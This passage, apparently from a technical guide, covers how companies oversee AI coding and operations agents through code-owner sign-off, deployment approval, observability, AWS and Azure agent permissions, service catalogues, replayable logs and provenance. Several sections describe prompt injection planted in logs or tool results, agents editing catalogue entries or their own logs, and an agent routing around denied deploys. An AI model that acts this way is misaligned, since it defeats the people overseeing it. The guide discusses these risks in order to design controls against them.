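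Such rules may apply to many changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI and found that 67.5% came from contributors who didn't own the code. Most of these pull requests closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Companies usually control merging more tightly than open-source projects do, so these figures may not apply to them.

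A protected deployment environment enforces approval later, when the merged code is about to reach customers. The team registers the live service as an environment and lists who may approve deployments to it. On GitHub, the deployment job pauses and can't read the environment's secrets until one of those people approves. If the deployment key is one of those secrets, this protects it only if ordinary jobs can't read a copy stored elsewhere.

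The code owner decides whether the change is right, and the deployment approver decides whether to release it now. The release decision can be hard to make well because one deployment may contain twenty merged changes and the approval screen may show little more than the job's name. High-risk changes are easier to judge if the team deploys them separately.

A two-person rule prevents anyone from completing a dangerous action alone. When agents are involved, the rule has to require two people rather than two accounts. Otherwise, an agent could open a pull request under its own account and the engineer who instructed it could approve the change without anyone else's involvement. GitHub's and GitLab's treatment of the requester, described earlier, is meant to prevent this for their own agents. A company that connects another agent itself may need a custom rule.

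The reviewer can create the same problem by editing the branch. If the database owner fixes a line in the agent's migration and then approves the result, nobody else has checked that line. Branch protection can prevent this by requiring approval from someone other than the last person to push, and it can dismiss approvals when new commits arrive. A model reviewer's approval shouldn't count as the second person's, since a model can't accept a risk on the finance department's behalf.

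### When reviewers can't keep up

All these rules depend on people having time to review. He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company didn't limit spending per developer, which makes it a favourable case for AI tools.

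| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The first row shows a 2.09-fold increase. Part of it reflects company-wide trends, and He and colleagues' main estimate of the gain from AI itself is 1.46-fold. The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of code reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to do.

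He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that revert an earlier change fell slightly. These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but He and colleagues warn that reverts are a coarse measure. Growth in total pull requests dilutes them, and they don't capture faults that engineers fix another way or haven't found.

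A simple queue shows what such growth does to a team. Suppose agents and engineers produce 35 changes a day and the reviewers can handle 40. Everything gets a review, with a little time to spare. If output then grows as it did per developer at that company:

- New changes per day: 35 × 2.09 ≈ 73
- Changes beyond the reviewers' capacity: 73 − 40 = 33
- Share that must skip human review or wait: 33 ÷ 73 ≈ 45%

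If the 33 wait, the backlog after 20 working days is 660 changes, which would take the whole team more than 16 days to clear even if nobody submitted anything new. Even with more reviewers, the shortfall would still be about 45% if total volume and the number of reviewers both grew at the company's rates, because there would be about 109 changes and capacity for only 60 reviews. With the lower estimate of 1.46 times and no new reviewers, the shortfall would be about 22%.

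Tiers determine which changes go without human review. Suppose 7 of the 73 daily changes are high-risk and each takes as long to review properly as three ordinary ones. They use 21 of the 40 review slots, which leaves 19 for the other 66 changes, so 47 have to rely on automated checks. Careful sign-off for high-risk changes therefore reduces the number of changes people review each day from 40 to 26.

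A team that finds 47 too many can slow the agents down. Wang and Liu list "verification backpressure" as the remedy when delegated work piles up faster than anyone can check it. The platform could refuse to start new agent tasks while more than a set number of changes await review. This gives up some of the speed the company bought the agents for, but unreviewed branches are of no use while they wait, and they go out of date.

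Unless teams deliberately decide otherwise, the busiest users of agents may get the least review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, and this rate hardly changed over time. For people who operate fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, and in a fixed group of active repositories it fell only to about 40%. The rate for AI-written pull requests in general was about 8 points lower than for others, but this gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so a small number of very active people may account for much of it.

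### Whether sign-off catches faults

Critics argue that sign-off mainly shifts blame from the people who set the deadlines and bought the agents to the approver, who has no time to find the fault but whose name is on the change when it fails. Last Week in AWS, a commentary on Amazon's cloud business, made a related complaint about Amazon's reply to separate reporting on Kiro, its AI coding tool. It argued that Amazon cared more about protecting the reputation of AI than the reputation of its own engineers.

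Some of the evidence supports the critics. At He and colleagues' company, about half of all pull requests received a human approval with no comment. Human review became much rarer, but reverts didn't rise, as they might have if reviewers had been catching many serious faults. However, automated review grew over the same period and may have caught some of those faults instead. At Meta, experts examined every production incident from the changes that RADAR handled and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer". This wording is ambiguous but seems to mean that a reviewer would not have caught the problems. Those changes had already passed a filter for low risk, so any remaining faults were likely to be hard to see.

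The reply is that people do read approval requests when they are few and well prepared. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, described earlier, fit this, since users reject whole-task plans far more often than permission prompts. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the surge, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have spread a fixed amount of attention over more work, but this doesn't show that they would comment more if the queue were shorter.

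Reviewers still engage with agents' work. Comparing changes by the same author in the same month and adjusting for size, He and colleagues found that AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied attracted more comments on average than people's, even though agents' pull requests merged faster. Comments are weak evidence of faults caught, since reviewers also comment on code that is merely confusing.

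None of these studies compares the same high-risk changes with and without a prepared sign-off. A company could test its own sign-off process by occasionally planting a known fault in a request, on a branch that can't deploy, and counting how often approvers notice. If they miss most of the faults, the company should put more effort into test copies, gradual releases and tested backups, which limit the damage regardless of who approved the change.

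Sign-off could still be worthwhile, because some decisions have nothing to do with faults in the code. The payments migration may be flawless and still lock the payments table for ten minutes. Someone has to decide whether the shop can accept that on a Friday evening. The approver can fairly take responsibility for that decision if they had time to consider it and the power to refuse.

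## Observability and service catalogues

Whoever approves a deployment needs to know how the service was behaving beforehand and whether the change improved it. Observability is the practice of recording enough about a running service to answer such questions. The recorded data, called telemetry, takes three main forms. A log is a timestamped record of an event, such as one payment timing out. A metric is a number measured over time, such as the share of payments that fail each minute. A trace records the path of a single request through each service and how long each step took.

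An agent asked to stop payment timeouts needs metrics to see when they began, logs to see which payments failed, and traces to see where the time went. A retry may help if most of the time was spent waiting for the card processor, but if it was spent waiting for a locked database table, every retry joins the same queue and makes the delay worse.

The agent needs telemetry again after the release. The team has to measure charges per order as well as the timeout rate, because a retry that charges a customer twice still ends in a success message, so timeouts could fall while the change does harm. The team should choose its measures before the release so that nobody can later pick whichever one improved. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says its operations agent writes plans that include steps to check that a fix worked and to revert it.

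### What telemetry contains and who can write to it

Logs often contain sensitive data unintentionally, such as customers' names and access tokens that appeared in an error message. AWS's *What's new* warns that if a request to its agent contains a field that the agent's interface doesn't define, the audit log stores that field without redaction. A password in a misspelt field would therefore end up in the log, and an agent that reads the log could repeat the password in a report or a chat channel.

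Permission to read telemetry can also be broad. Azure SRE Agent is Microsoft's agent for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* explains that the agent can query logs and metrics in every resource group (a set of cloud resources managed together) that a team assigns to it. The team can remove a whole group but can't revoke individual permissions within it. A team that wants the agent to see error rates but not customers' details should remove those details before they reach the log store, which also keeps them from anyone else who reads the logs.

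Outsiders can write to telemetry because services record what people send them. An attacker can use this to plant a prompt injection or to create misleading evidence. For example, a flood of malformed requests can produce a convincing pattern of errors that leads the agent to blame a healthy component. Anyone who can send traffic can change the metrics, even though metrics are a poor place to hide instructions.

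An agent should therefore be unable to change anything while it investigates. AWS runs its agent's code in a new microVM for each investigation, and a proxy restricts the code to read-only calls to AWS services. This protects the services, but the agent can still reach the wrong conclusion and propose a harmful fix, so the approver needs to see the log lines and traces behind the proposal as well as the agent's summary. AWS's agent also keeps memories between investigations, so a mistake stored in memory could affect later investigations.

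### Steps of operational authority

An organisation can give an operations agent authority in five steps: read, diagnose, propose, act with approval, and act alone within limits. Microsoft and AWS both support the early steps but differ on the last. AWS introduced AWS Ops Agent in December 2026 as the successor to its DevOps Agent, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026).

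| Step | Azure SRE Agent | AWS's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Logs, metrics and settings in the assigned resource groups | Whatever its roles allow, which AWS advises keeping read-only |
| Diagnose | On request, on a schedule or after an incident | On request or after an alarm |
| Propose | A specific action and its likely side effects | A mitigation plan |
| Act with approval | Review mode. Only an administrator can approve. | "Directed actions", off by default for changes. An operator approves each one. |
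| Act alone within limits | Autonomous mode | Not for directed actions, under the rules published in August 2026 |

**Azure.** Microsoft's *Run modes* distinguishes an agent's mode, which determines whether it asks before acting, from its permissions, which determine what it can access. An agent in Autonomous mode with only read permissions can't restart a service unless an administrator lets it use their access.

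The agent's overall mode is Review, but each incident response plan and scheduled task has its own mode, which defaults to Autonomous. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, so teams that want to follow this advice need to change the default in their production response plans.

Review mode requires approval only before operations on Azure infrastructure, such as a restart. The agent can send an email or post a message to colleagues without approval unless the team adds its own rule, even though an email is harder to undo than a restart.

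Some permissions are broader than they sound. Even an agent at the "Reader" level can close alerts and change monitoring settings across the whole subscription, the account that contains the resource groups. If the agent mistakes a failed fix to the payments service for a successful one, it could close the alert that would have shown an engineer the problem remained. When an administrator lends the agent access during a deep investigation, the agent can reuse that access for every operation in the task, not just the command that prompted the request.

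**AWS** ties an approval more closely to one action. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested directed actions three days after their release. AWS's ready-made role for the agent allows almost everything except managing identities and credentials, but it only sets the maximum permissions. After each approval, the agent receives temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation and resources. AWS issues these only for operations on a list it maintains. The agent also refuses to delete resources or loosen permission boundaries, even if the operator approves.

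Takayama tried the agent on two prepared network faults. In one, someone had removed the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent planned to restore the rule, but the platform blocked this because the operation wasn't on AWS's list. In the other, the agent asked to add a missing network route, Takayama approved, and the application recovered. Azure's agent has no comparable list. According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, it can run any command in Azure's command-line tool. This makes it useful for more repairs, but preventing harmful changes depends more on its permissions and the approver.

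By December 2026, AWS had added instructions for running a mitigation plan one stage at a time, stopping it, and rolling back its changes, according to its *Document history*. Running a plan in stages lets the operator check the metrics before approving the next change.

The published performance figures come from the vendor, AWS, which says customers and partners reported resolving incidents up to 75% faster during the preview, with 94% accuracy in finding the root cause. The 75% is a best case, and even if the 94% held for a team with 200 incidents a year, 12 diagnoses would be wrong. A person might catch those errors when the agent only proposes a fix, but not when it acts alone.

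Microsoft suggests keeping the agent in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous for the kinds of action the team consistently approves. Consistent approval is weak evidence that an action works, because people approve prompts so readily. Counting how often the actions worked would be better, though a few weeks may not produce enough cases. If 20 restarts in a row succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, since (1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05.

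Limits on what an agent can do without human approval should therefore assume that some actions will fail. The payments team might let the agent restart one copy of the service at a time, at most twice an hour, and make it stop if errors rise. Something outside the agent has to enforce those limits. MarketBeat reports that Delta Air Lines, whose agents work under human supervision, built a gateway that can cut off traffic to an agent within seconds if its evaluation scores cross a threshold.

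An agent can also act alone without touching the live service. AWS describes a pipeline in which a failed upgrade automatically triggers a diagnosis and a pull request with a fix. The fix then goes through the same checks as any other pull request.

### Gradual release and automatic rollback

After a change is approved, the platform can release it gradually. It sends a small share of traffic to the new version and increases that share only if the measurements stay within acceptable limits. Teams often do this with a feature flag, a setting that turns a piece of code on for chosen users.

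In an example from AWS, its agent reviews a change to how an online checkout calculates tax and finds no feature flag. It recommends adding one, then releasing the change first to internal test accounts and then to 5% of production traffic. The developer can follow this advice or record a reason for going ahead without a flag. A company that wants to make the release stages mandatory has to enforce them in its deployment service.

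Suppose the shop takes 12,000 payments an hour, and faulty retry code charges 1% of customers twice. If the team needs 20 minutes to notice, the result depends on the size of the release:

| | Full release | 5% release |
|---|---|---|
| Payments through the new version | 4,000 | 200 |
| Customers charged twice | 40 | 2 |
| Duplicate charges as a share of all payments | 1% | 0.05% |

The smaller release does less harm but makes the fault harder to see. An alarm that watches all payments together could easily miss a rate of 0.05%, so the platform has to measure the new version separately, where the rate is still 1%. Rare faults need a longer trial, because a fault that affects one payment in 1,000 has about an 82% chance of not appearing in the first 200.

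With automatic rollback, the platform returns all traffic to the old version when a measurement crosses a limit the team set beforehand. AWS's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback* describes a team without it that deploys by hand, tests afterwards, discovers that customers have lost their connections, and only then starts a manual rollback, with each step prolonging the outage. The agent that wrote the change shouldn't be able to edit the limits or choose the measurements, for the same reason that it shouldn't control its own tests.

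Rollback works only if the old version can still run. If the payments migration had renamed a column, the old code would query a column that no longer existed. The team can avoid this by first adding the new column, which the old code ignores, and releasing the retry code later. Separating the two releases also follows AWS's advice not to bundle independent changes, which are hard to reverse together.

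### Effects that a rollback leaves behind

AWS's *Recover from failed changes* says that before approving a change, teams should plan how to restore the earlier configuration, but adds that not every change is reversible. It helps to distinguish reversible actions, whose earlier state the team can restore, from compensable ones, which the team can only offset with another action.

| Effect of the payments release | Kind | What the team can do |
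|---|---|---|
| Customers use the new retry code | Reversible | Send traffic back to the old version |
| The database has an extra, empty column | Reversible | Remove it, or leave it unused |
| A customer has paid twice | Compensable | Refund the second payment |
| A customer has received a wrong receipt | Compensable | Send a correction |
| An outsider has received customers' details | Neither | Close the leak and tell the people affected |

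Compensation can be incomplete. A refund returns the money, but the customer may already have gone overdrawn. The unique payment identifiers in the agent's migration would help the team find the duplicate charges, and the agent could prepare a list of refunds. But issuing the refunds is another payment operation, and a mistake could lose money too, so somebody from finance should approve the list.

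Gradual release can reduce the number of irreversible effects but can't repair them, so the main protection has to come before the action, through approval and a trial on a copy. For database changes, AWS announced a preview feature that gives an agent an isolated branch of a production database and masks the sensitive data in it.

### What a service catalogue records

To choose an approver and a release path, a platform needs facts about the service that aren't in its telemetry, such as who is responsible for it. A service catalogue is an organisation's register of its software services, with their owners, importance and dependencies. Backstage, an open-source system that Spotify developed, stores each service's entry in a short file. One for the payments service might look like this:

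```
apiVersion: backstage.io/v1alpha1
kind: Component
metadata:
  name: payments
  labels:
    shop.example/importance: critical
spec:
  type: service
  lifecycle: production
  owner: payments-team
  system: checkout
  dependsOn:
    - resource:default/payments-db
```

Spotify's *Descriptor Format of Catalog Entities* requires a type, a lifecycle stage and an owner for each component. The "production" stage means only that the component is established and maintained. Backstage has no standard field for importance, so the shop has added its own label. Entries can also contain annotations that point to other systems, such as dashboards or the on-call rota.

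Backstage turns these fields into relations that work in both directions. Because the payments service depends on `payments-db`, anyone who looks up the database can see that the payments service needs it. The database's own entry names `database-owners` as its owner. If the finance department's reporting program also lists the database as a dependency, anyone who looks up the database can see both dependents.

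Other tools, such as the observability platform Datadog, can import the owner, lifecycle stage and dependencies from Backstage entries. Cloudflare's design for software that employees generate with AI includes a similar register that also records each program's data sources and usage. Tags link the running resources to their owner, so an engineer who finds a program causing problems can tell whom to contact.

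### From the entry to an approver and a release path

When the payments agent opens its pull request, the platform can find the affected entries and apply the company's rules to them:

| Fact in the catalogue | Decision for the timeout fix |
|---|---|
| `payments-team` owns the service | Someone on that team who didn't request the work approves the retry code and the exact build. |
| `database-owners` owns the database | One of its members approves the migration. |
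| The service's importance is "critical" | The release starts with test accounts, then moves to 5% of customers, with automatic rollback. |
| Finance's reports depend on the database | The platform tells finance about the new column. If the migration removed data, finance would also have to approve it. |

The migration runs after its owner has seen the results from a test copy. The retry code is then released in stages. If the label were "low" instead of "critical", the company's rules might allow an immediate full release, but the kind of change would still set the minimum approval tier.

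Using Backstage's ownership field to choose approvers goes beyond its intended purpose. Spotify's *Well-known Relations between Catalog Entities* says the field is mainly for display and that automated processes shouldn't use it to assign authorisation in running systems. Doing so is risky because the entry may be an ordinary file in the service's repository, and an agent that can edit it could name a more convenient owner or lower the service's listed importance. Backstage may also take the owner from a `CODEOWNERS` file, in which case neither source can be used to check the other.

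A platform can heed this warning by using the catalogue only to find the person to ask. The authority to approve changes to the payments database comes from a separate list, which neither the agent nor the service's developers can edit alone. If the catalogue and the list differ, the change waits until somebody resolves the difference. Maintaining two records is probably worthwhile for critical services but excessive for low-risk ones.

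### When the entry is out of date

Suppose the company gives responsibility for the payments database to a new ledger team in October, but nobody updates the catalogue or the list of approvers. In December, the platform sends the agent's migration to `database-owners`. An engineer there remembers the table well, reads the script and the test results, and approves. The record shows a named person, the right commit and good evidence. But the engineer doesn't know that the ledger team is running its year-end export that evening, and the migration locks the table halfway through the export.

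If the catalogue lists an out-of-date owner, the approval request goes to the wrong person, even though the release path is still correct. If a new fraud-detection service reads the table but no catalogue entry mentions it, nobody warns the fraud team. The release may also move too fast if the importance label dates from the service's trial period.

Backstage can report an error when it fails to load an entry, for example because a file is missing. An entry that loads correctly but names last year's owner produces no such error, so the platform has to compare the catalogue with other evidence:

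- **Owner.** The platform can check who has recently answered the database's alerts and merged changes to it. If the ledger team has done all of this since October, the entry is probably wrong.
- **Dependencies.** Traces and database connections show which services actually use the table. The period has to be long enough, because a week of traces would miss a report that runs once a month.
- **Importance.** A "low" label on a service that handles thousands of payments an hour deserves a question.

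None of these signs proves who has authority. The engineers who answer the alerts may only be covering for colleagues, so the platform shouldn't reassign ownership automatically. It can hold the migration and ask both teams who owns the service. The approval screen should let the engineer answer "this is no longer ours", because someone who can only approve or reject may approve just to be helpful.

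AWS's *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes* recommends making changes visible to the owners of other services so that they can diagnose a failure sooner. Announcing the migration in advance could also have prevented this failure, because the ledger team might have seen the announcement even though the catalogue didn't name that team. An agent that notices the mismatch can propose a correction to the catalogue entry, but both the old and new owners should approve it because it determines who approves the next migration.

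## Reproducibility and records

After a faulty release, a team has to find out what the agent did, what people approved and which version reached customers. It can check some of this by doing the work again, but the rest depends on records. "Reproducible" can refer to four different things here, and some are much harder to achieve than others:

| What the team repeats | Achievable? | In the payments example |
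|---|---|---|
| The environment | Yes, apart from outside services | CI tests the retry code with the same compiler and libraries that the agent used. |
| The recorded run | Yes, if the harness saved every model and tool response | An investigator steps through the agent's session without touching the database. |
| The model's output | Only under tight conditions | The model receives the same prompt and writes the same retry code. |
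| The build | Usually, with some work | A second machine turns the merged source into an identical program. |

### Why the same prompt gives different output

A model generates text one word fragment at a time, and each fragment is often selected partly at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. The same prompt can often produce different text even at a "temperature" of zero, where the most likely fragment is always selected and the text should therefore be identical.

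Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test that sent an open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

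The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. One user's result therefore depends on how busy the server is. The effect is usually tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally likely fragments of text the model chooses, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice.

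When Thinking Machines Lab made the order of additions independent of the batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, its improved version took 42 seconds instead of 26.

The slowdown can be much greater. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoRun* that this method reduced a server's output by up to 74%. Their alternative, also called CoRun, processes each prompt alone and pads the batch of replies in progress to a fixed size, so that faster standard code always adds numbers in the same order. One step of generation took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with the older method and 32.6 with CoRun. CoRun guarantees the same output only when the hardware, software, model and settings are the same. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for repeatable output can slow everyone sharing the server. In its example, total output fell by 56%.

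Companies that run open models on their own servers can turn on a deterministic mode in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs. In late November 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still described its mode as beta. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, its mode works with only three of the components that can handle a central step of the model's calculation. A company that rents a hosted model can't change how the provider's servers do arithmetic, and the provider may update or retire the model. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee that a remote service will return the same output for the same input.

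The payments agent might not produce the same patch twice, even if its model always gave the same output for the same prompt. The production logs would have changed by the second run, and different log lines in the prompt can lead the agent to take different steps.

### Fixing the environment and the build

The name of a container image, such as `payments-build:latest`, may refer to a different image tomorrow. A digest is a hash of the image's contents, so a team that pins an image by its digest gets exactly that image or an error. A lock file does the same for dependencies by listing the exact version of every library, including those that other libraries need, usually with a hash of each. Without a lock file, an installation in June may use newer versions than one in December did.

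A filesystem snapshot copies the sandbox's files at a particular moment, including those not recorded in any list, such as a tool the agent installed by hand. Cloudflare promotes snapshots for resuming work quickly, but investigators could also use one to see the workspace as the agent left it. A snapshot is a poor starting point for a release because it also preserves any secrets or malicious packages in the sandbox.

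None of these methods captures the live database or the card processor. To recreate the whole situation, the team needs a copy or a simulation of each.

A hermetic build can use only the inputs it declares, so it cannot fetch the newest version of a library or pick up a setting that exists on only one machine. To get identical files, the team must also remove differences such as build timestamps. Two machines that build the same source should then produce programs with the same hash. If the hashes differ, the build may have an undeclared input, or someone may have altered one of the programs.

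### Replaying a run without repeating its effects

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, an open-source system for running agents that saves every event in an append-only log. It stores each model response under a hash of the complete request, and each tool result under the tool's name and a hash of its arguments. During a replay, ActiveGraph answers matching requests with the saved responses instead of making new calls. In strict mode, it also compares the new events with the recorded ones and reports the first difference.

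Saved responses also make it cheaper to try a variation. If a team changes one setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, it pays for new model calls only from that step on.

In a replay of the payments task, the deployment tool would return its old success message without deploying anything, but only if the log includes tool results. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an experimental recorder whose default replay mode saves the cost of model calls but still sends tool calls to the real environment. In the paper's tests, none of ten replays called a live model, but only two of the ten workloads ran to completion. NovaFabric replaces a tool with a dry run if the tool's recorded risk exceeds a set limit. If someone had labelled the migration tool as harmless, a replay could run the migration again. The safest choice for an investigation is NovaFabric's "forensic" mode, which displays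 the timeline without executing anything.

A log contains responses only to the requests the agent made during the recorded run. If the team changes the prompt and the agent sends a new database query, the replay system needs a rule for handling that query, such as stopping the replay or using a simulated database.

Records also help when a run crashes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a log with separate entries for restarts and completed side effects. A program can check this log for side effects that happened twice, which would be hard to establish from a written account of the recovery.

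### What a reviewer needs to repeat

A review needs a repeatable environment, repeatable checks and a repeatable build, but it doesn't need the model to take the same path to the patch again. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A reviewer decides whether a particular change should take effect.
2. The decision relies on checks, and a check that gives different results for the same code is poor evidence.
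3. Approving the source protects customers only if the running program came from that source.
4. Generating the patch again would reveal little about whether it is correct.

Two agents that produce the same diff in different ways have proposed the same software, so it makes sense to judge the diff itself, provided it contains all of the agent's effects.

Suppose the payments test passes only on machines that have an undeclared library. The reviewer sees a pass that is weak evidence of how the code will behave in production. Pinned images and lock files make this much less likely, although test results can still vary for other reasons, such as timing.

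Repeatable builds matter because they support the premise about the running program. If a second machine produces a matching hash, that is good evidence that nobody tampered with the build.

Generating the patch again is the least useful repetition, because the model may write the same double-charging code both times. According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili, *Replayable Financial Agents* found no detectable correlation, across thousands of runs, between the consistency of agents' decisions and their accuracy. Teams don't ask human engineers to write a patch a second time either. A reviewer may still want to know how the agent produced the patch, for example whether it read a stranger's instructions just before adding a library, but a record of the original run can show that.

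### When the path matters

This argument is harder to defend when investigating an incident. Suppose the payments agent ran its migration on the live database during the task, before anyone had reviewed the migration. The final source and a repeatable build won't explain why the agent ran it.

The investigators need to know what the agent had read, because the remedy depends on it. If a settings file wrongly labelled the live database as a test copy, the company should correct the file. If an earlier tool result had identified the database as live, restricting the agent's access would probably be a better remedy.

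The company therefore needs a record of the path, but doesn't need to be able to make the model repeat it. Running the model again creates a new path, which may not contain the mistake.

New runs can still help estimate how often the mistake happens. The team could restore the snapshot, connect a simulated database and run the task 20 times. If the agent chooses the wrong database in 12 runs, the team has a systematic problem. If it never chooses the wrong one, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, by the same calculation as for the 20 successful restarts.

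The record won't include the model's internal computation, and the agent's own account of its reasons may be wrong. Summaries also lose information, so investigators should have the original events. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) found that AI-written summaries of session logs shortened or obscured the agent's decisions.

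### What a provenance attestation proves

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of how, from what and by whom a software artefact was produced. in-toto is an open framework for writing such statements. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a statement about a build should contain and sets levels of protection for the build. An attestation for the payments service would include:

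| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | The hash of the finished program |
| Source | The repository and the exact commit |
| Instructions | The build workflow and its settings |
| Inputs | The base image and libraries, as far as the platform recorded them |
| Builder | The identity of the build platform |

The build platform, not the agent or the engineer, normally signs the provenance statement. SLSA's first build level requires only that provenance exist. The second requires a hosted platform to sign it, and the third also requires the platform to isolate builds from each other and keep the signing key away from the build's own steps. This matters for agents because their code may run during the build, and a build script that could read the key could sign a false statement about a different program.

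An attestation can block a release only if something checks it first. The deployment service can check that the program's hash matches the attestation, that the company's own platform signed the attestation, and that the source came from the main branch. It would then reject a program that someone built on a laptop or from the agent's unmerged branch.

A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed the statement and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the retry code charges customers only once, that the reviewer read the diff or that the listed libraries are safe. The statement may also be false if an attacker controls the build platform. A separate build can expose this, because the untampered program would have a different hash.

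Build provenance starts from the finished source, so it normally leaves out how the agent wrote that source. Seyedkazemi Ardebili argues that in-toto's sequence of steps suits a build better than an agent's branching, unpredictable run. NovaFabric signs the record of a whole agent session in the same format.

### Recording an agent's part in a commit

Git records an author for each commit, and teams can add "trailers", which are labelled lines at the end of the commit message. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) found that agents most often identify themselves in a co-author trailer. Less commonly, they appear as the author. Some add another trailer such as "Generated by", and others leave no mark.

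Claude Code adds a co-author trailer with the model's name to commits, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), which collected almost 7.8 million commits with this trailer from 13 months of public GitHub activity.

A commit without an agent trailer may still contain code written by an agent. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a mathematics project in which language models generated all the code, but only 788 of its 2,778 commits (28.4%) were marked as an agent's work. Early in the project, agents ran in developers' terminals and committed under the developers' default Git identities. The team set up separate identities and trailers later.

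Trailers also apply to whole commits, so if an engineer rewrites half of the agent's migration before committing it, the trailer doesn't show which half. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that reviewers rarely know exactly which lines an AI wrote.

For the payments team, a link to the record of the run would be more useful than a precise count of AI-written lines. The commit message might end like this, with an extra trailer that the company has defined itself:

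```
Add a unique identifier to each payment

Co-authored-by: payments-coding-agent
Agent-run: run-4471
```

Anyone who can write a commit message can type these lines, so the platform should add them or check them against its own records. On the separate question of responsibility, *Bridging the Gap* treats the person who directs the work as its author, however much of the code the agent wrote, so somebody else has to verify it.

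### Records of the agent's conduct

Ordinary security logs show that a process started, a file changed or a program tried to connect to a server. They don't show what the user had asked for. Codex can export its own events through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for telemetry, and OpenAI lists several kinds:

| Event | What it adds to an investigation |
|---|---|
| User prompt | The request the agent was working on |
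| Tool approval decision | Whether an action received approval |
| Tool result | What came back after the action |
| MCP server use | Which outside tools the agent called |
| Network decision | Whether the proxy allowed or blocked a connection |

When security software on an OpenAI employee's computer reports unusual behaviour by Codex, an AI triage agent examines it. Suppose the payments agent contacted an unfamiliar server. The triage agent could compare the connection with the engineer's request and check whether anyone had approved it and whether the proxy had blocked it. The triage agent then passes its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the behaviour was expected, a harmless mistake or a reason to escalate.

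OpenAI gives no figures for how often this analysis is right. The triage agent also reads tool results, which may contain a prompt injection that describes an attack as routine maintenance. The agent should therefore not be able to close alerts or delete logs.

OpenAI uses the same events to see how often the network controls block or interrupt people. A rule that keeps stopping harmless work may need changing.

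Investigators also need to know whether events are missing. Jin and colleagues require Agentao to record a decision for every attempted tool call, and a start and an end for every call that runs. A start without an end then indicates a possible crash or a lost entry. Denied calls need a record too, because the team should know if an agent tried to deploy three times before finding another route.

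### Protecting the record

An agent that can edit its own log can hide its actions, deliberately or by accident. The harness should send events to a separate store as they happen, using an account that can add entries but not change or delete them. Some cloud storage services can also prevent anyone, including administrators, from deleting a file before a set date.

A hash chain makes later changes detectable. If eᵢ is the i-th entry, H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, each new hash covers the entry and the previous hash:

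hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Changing entry 40 changes its hash and every hash after it. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly store the latest hash somewhere else. It can also have an outside service timestamp and sign the hash.

Tamper protection doesn't make a record complete or accurate. In its developer's tests, NovaFabric detected all three kinds of tampering and recorded every expected model call and MCP tool call. But it captured only about 65% of the kinds of evidence that the test scenarios should have produced. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also warns that anyone with the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

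NovaFabric and Zabolotnii differ on how to handle a recording failure. NovaFabric lets the agent continue and may drop events, so that recording never interrupts the work. Zabolotnii treats a missing record as an operational failure. The payments team could reasonably let the agent keep reading source files during a fault in the log store, but refuse the live migration until recording works again.

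### Retention and the privacy of prompts

A detailed record may contain passwords, customers' details and whatever employees type to the agent. The `log_user_prompt` setting in Codex controls whether exported events include prompts. OpenAI turns it on in its published example. Without the prompt, investigators can still see that the agent deployed a service, but they may not be able to tell whether an engineer asked for it.

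Automatic redaction helps with secrets that have a recognisable form. After its developer fixed the redaction rules, NovaFabric removed all 14 types of planted credentials in one test and left nine harmless lookalikes unchanged. It can sign a statement that it removed a secret from a particular place, but the statement doesn't prove that no other secrets remain.

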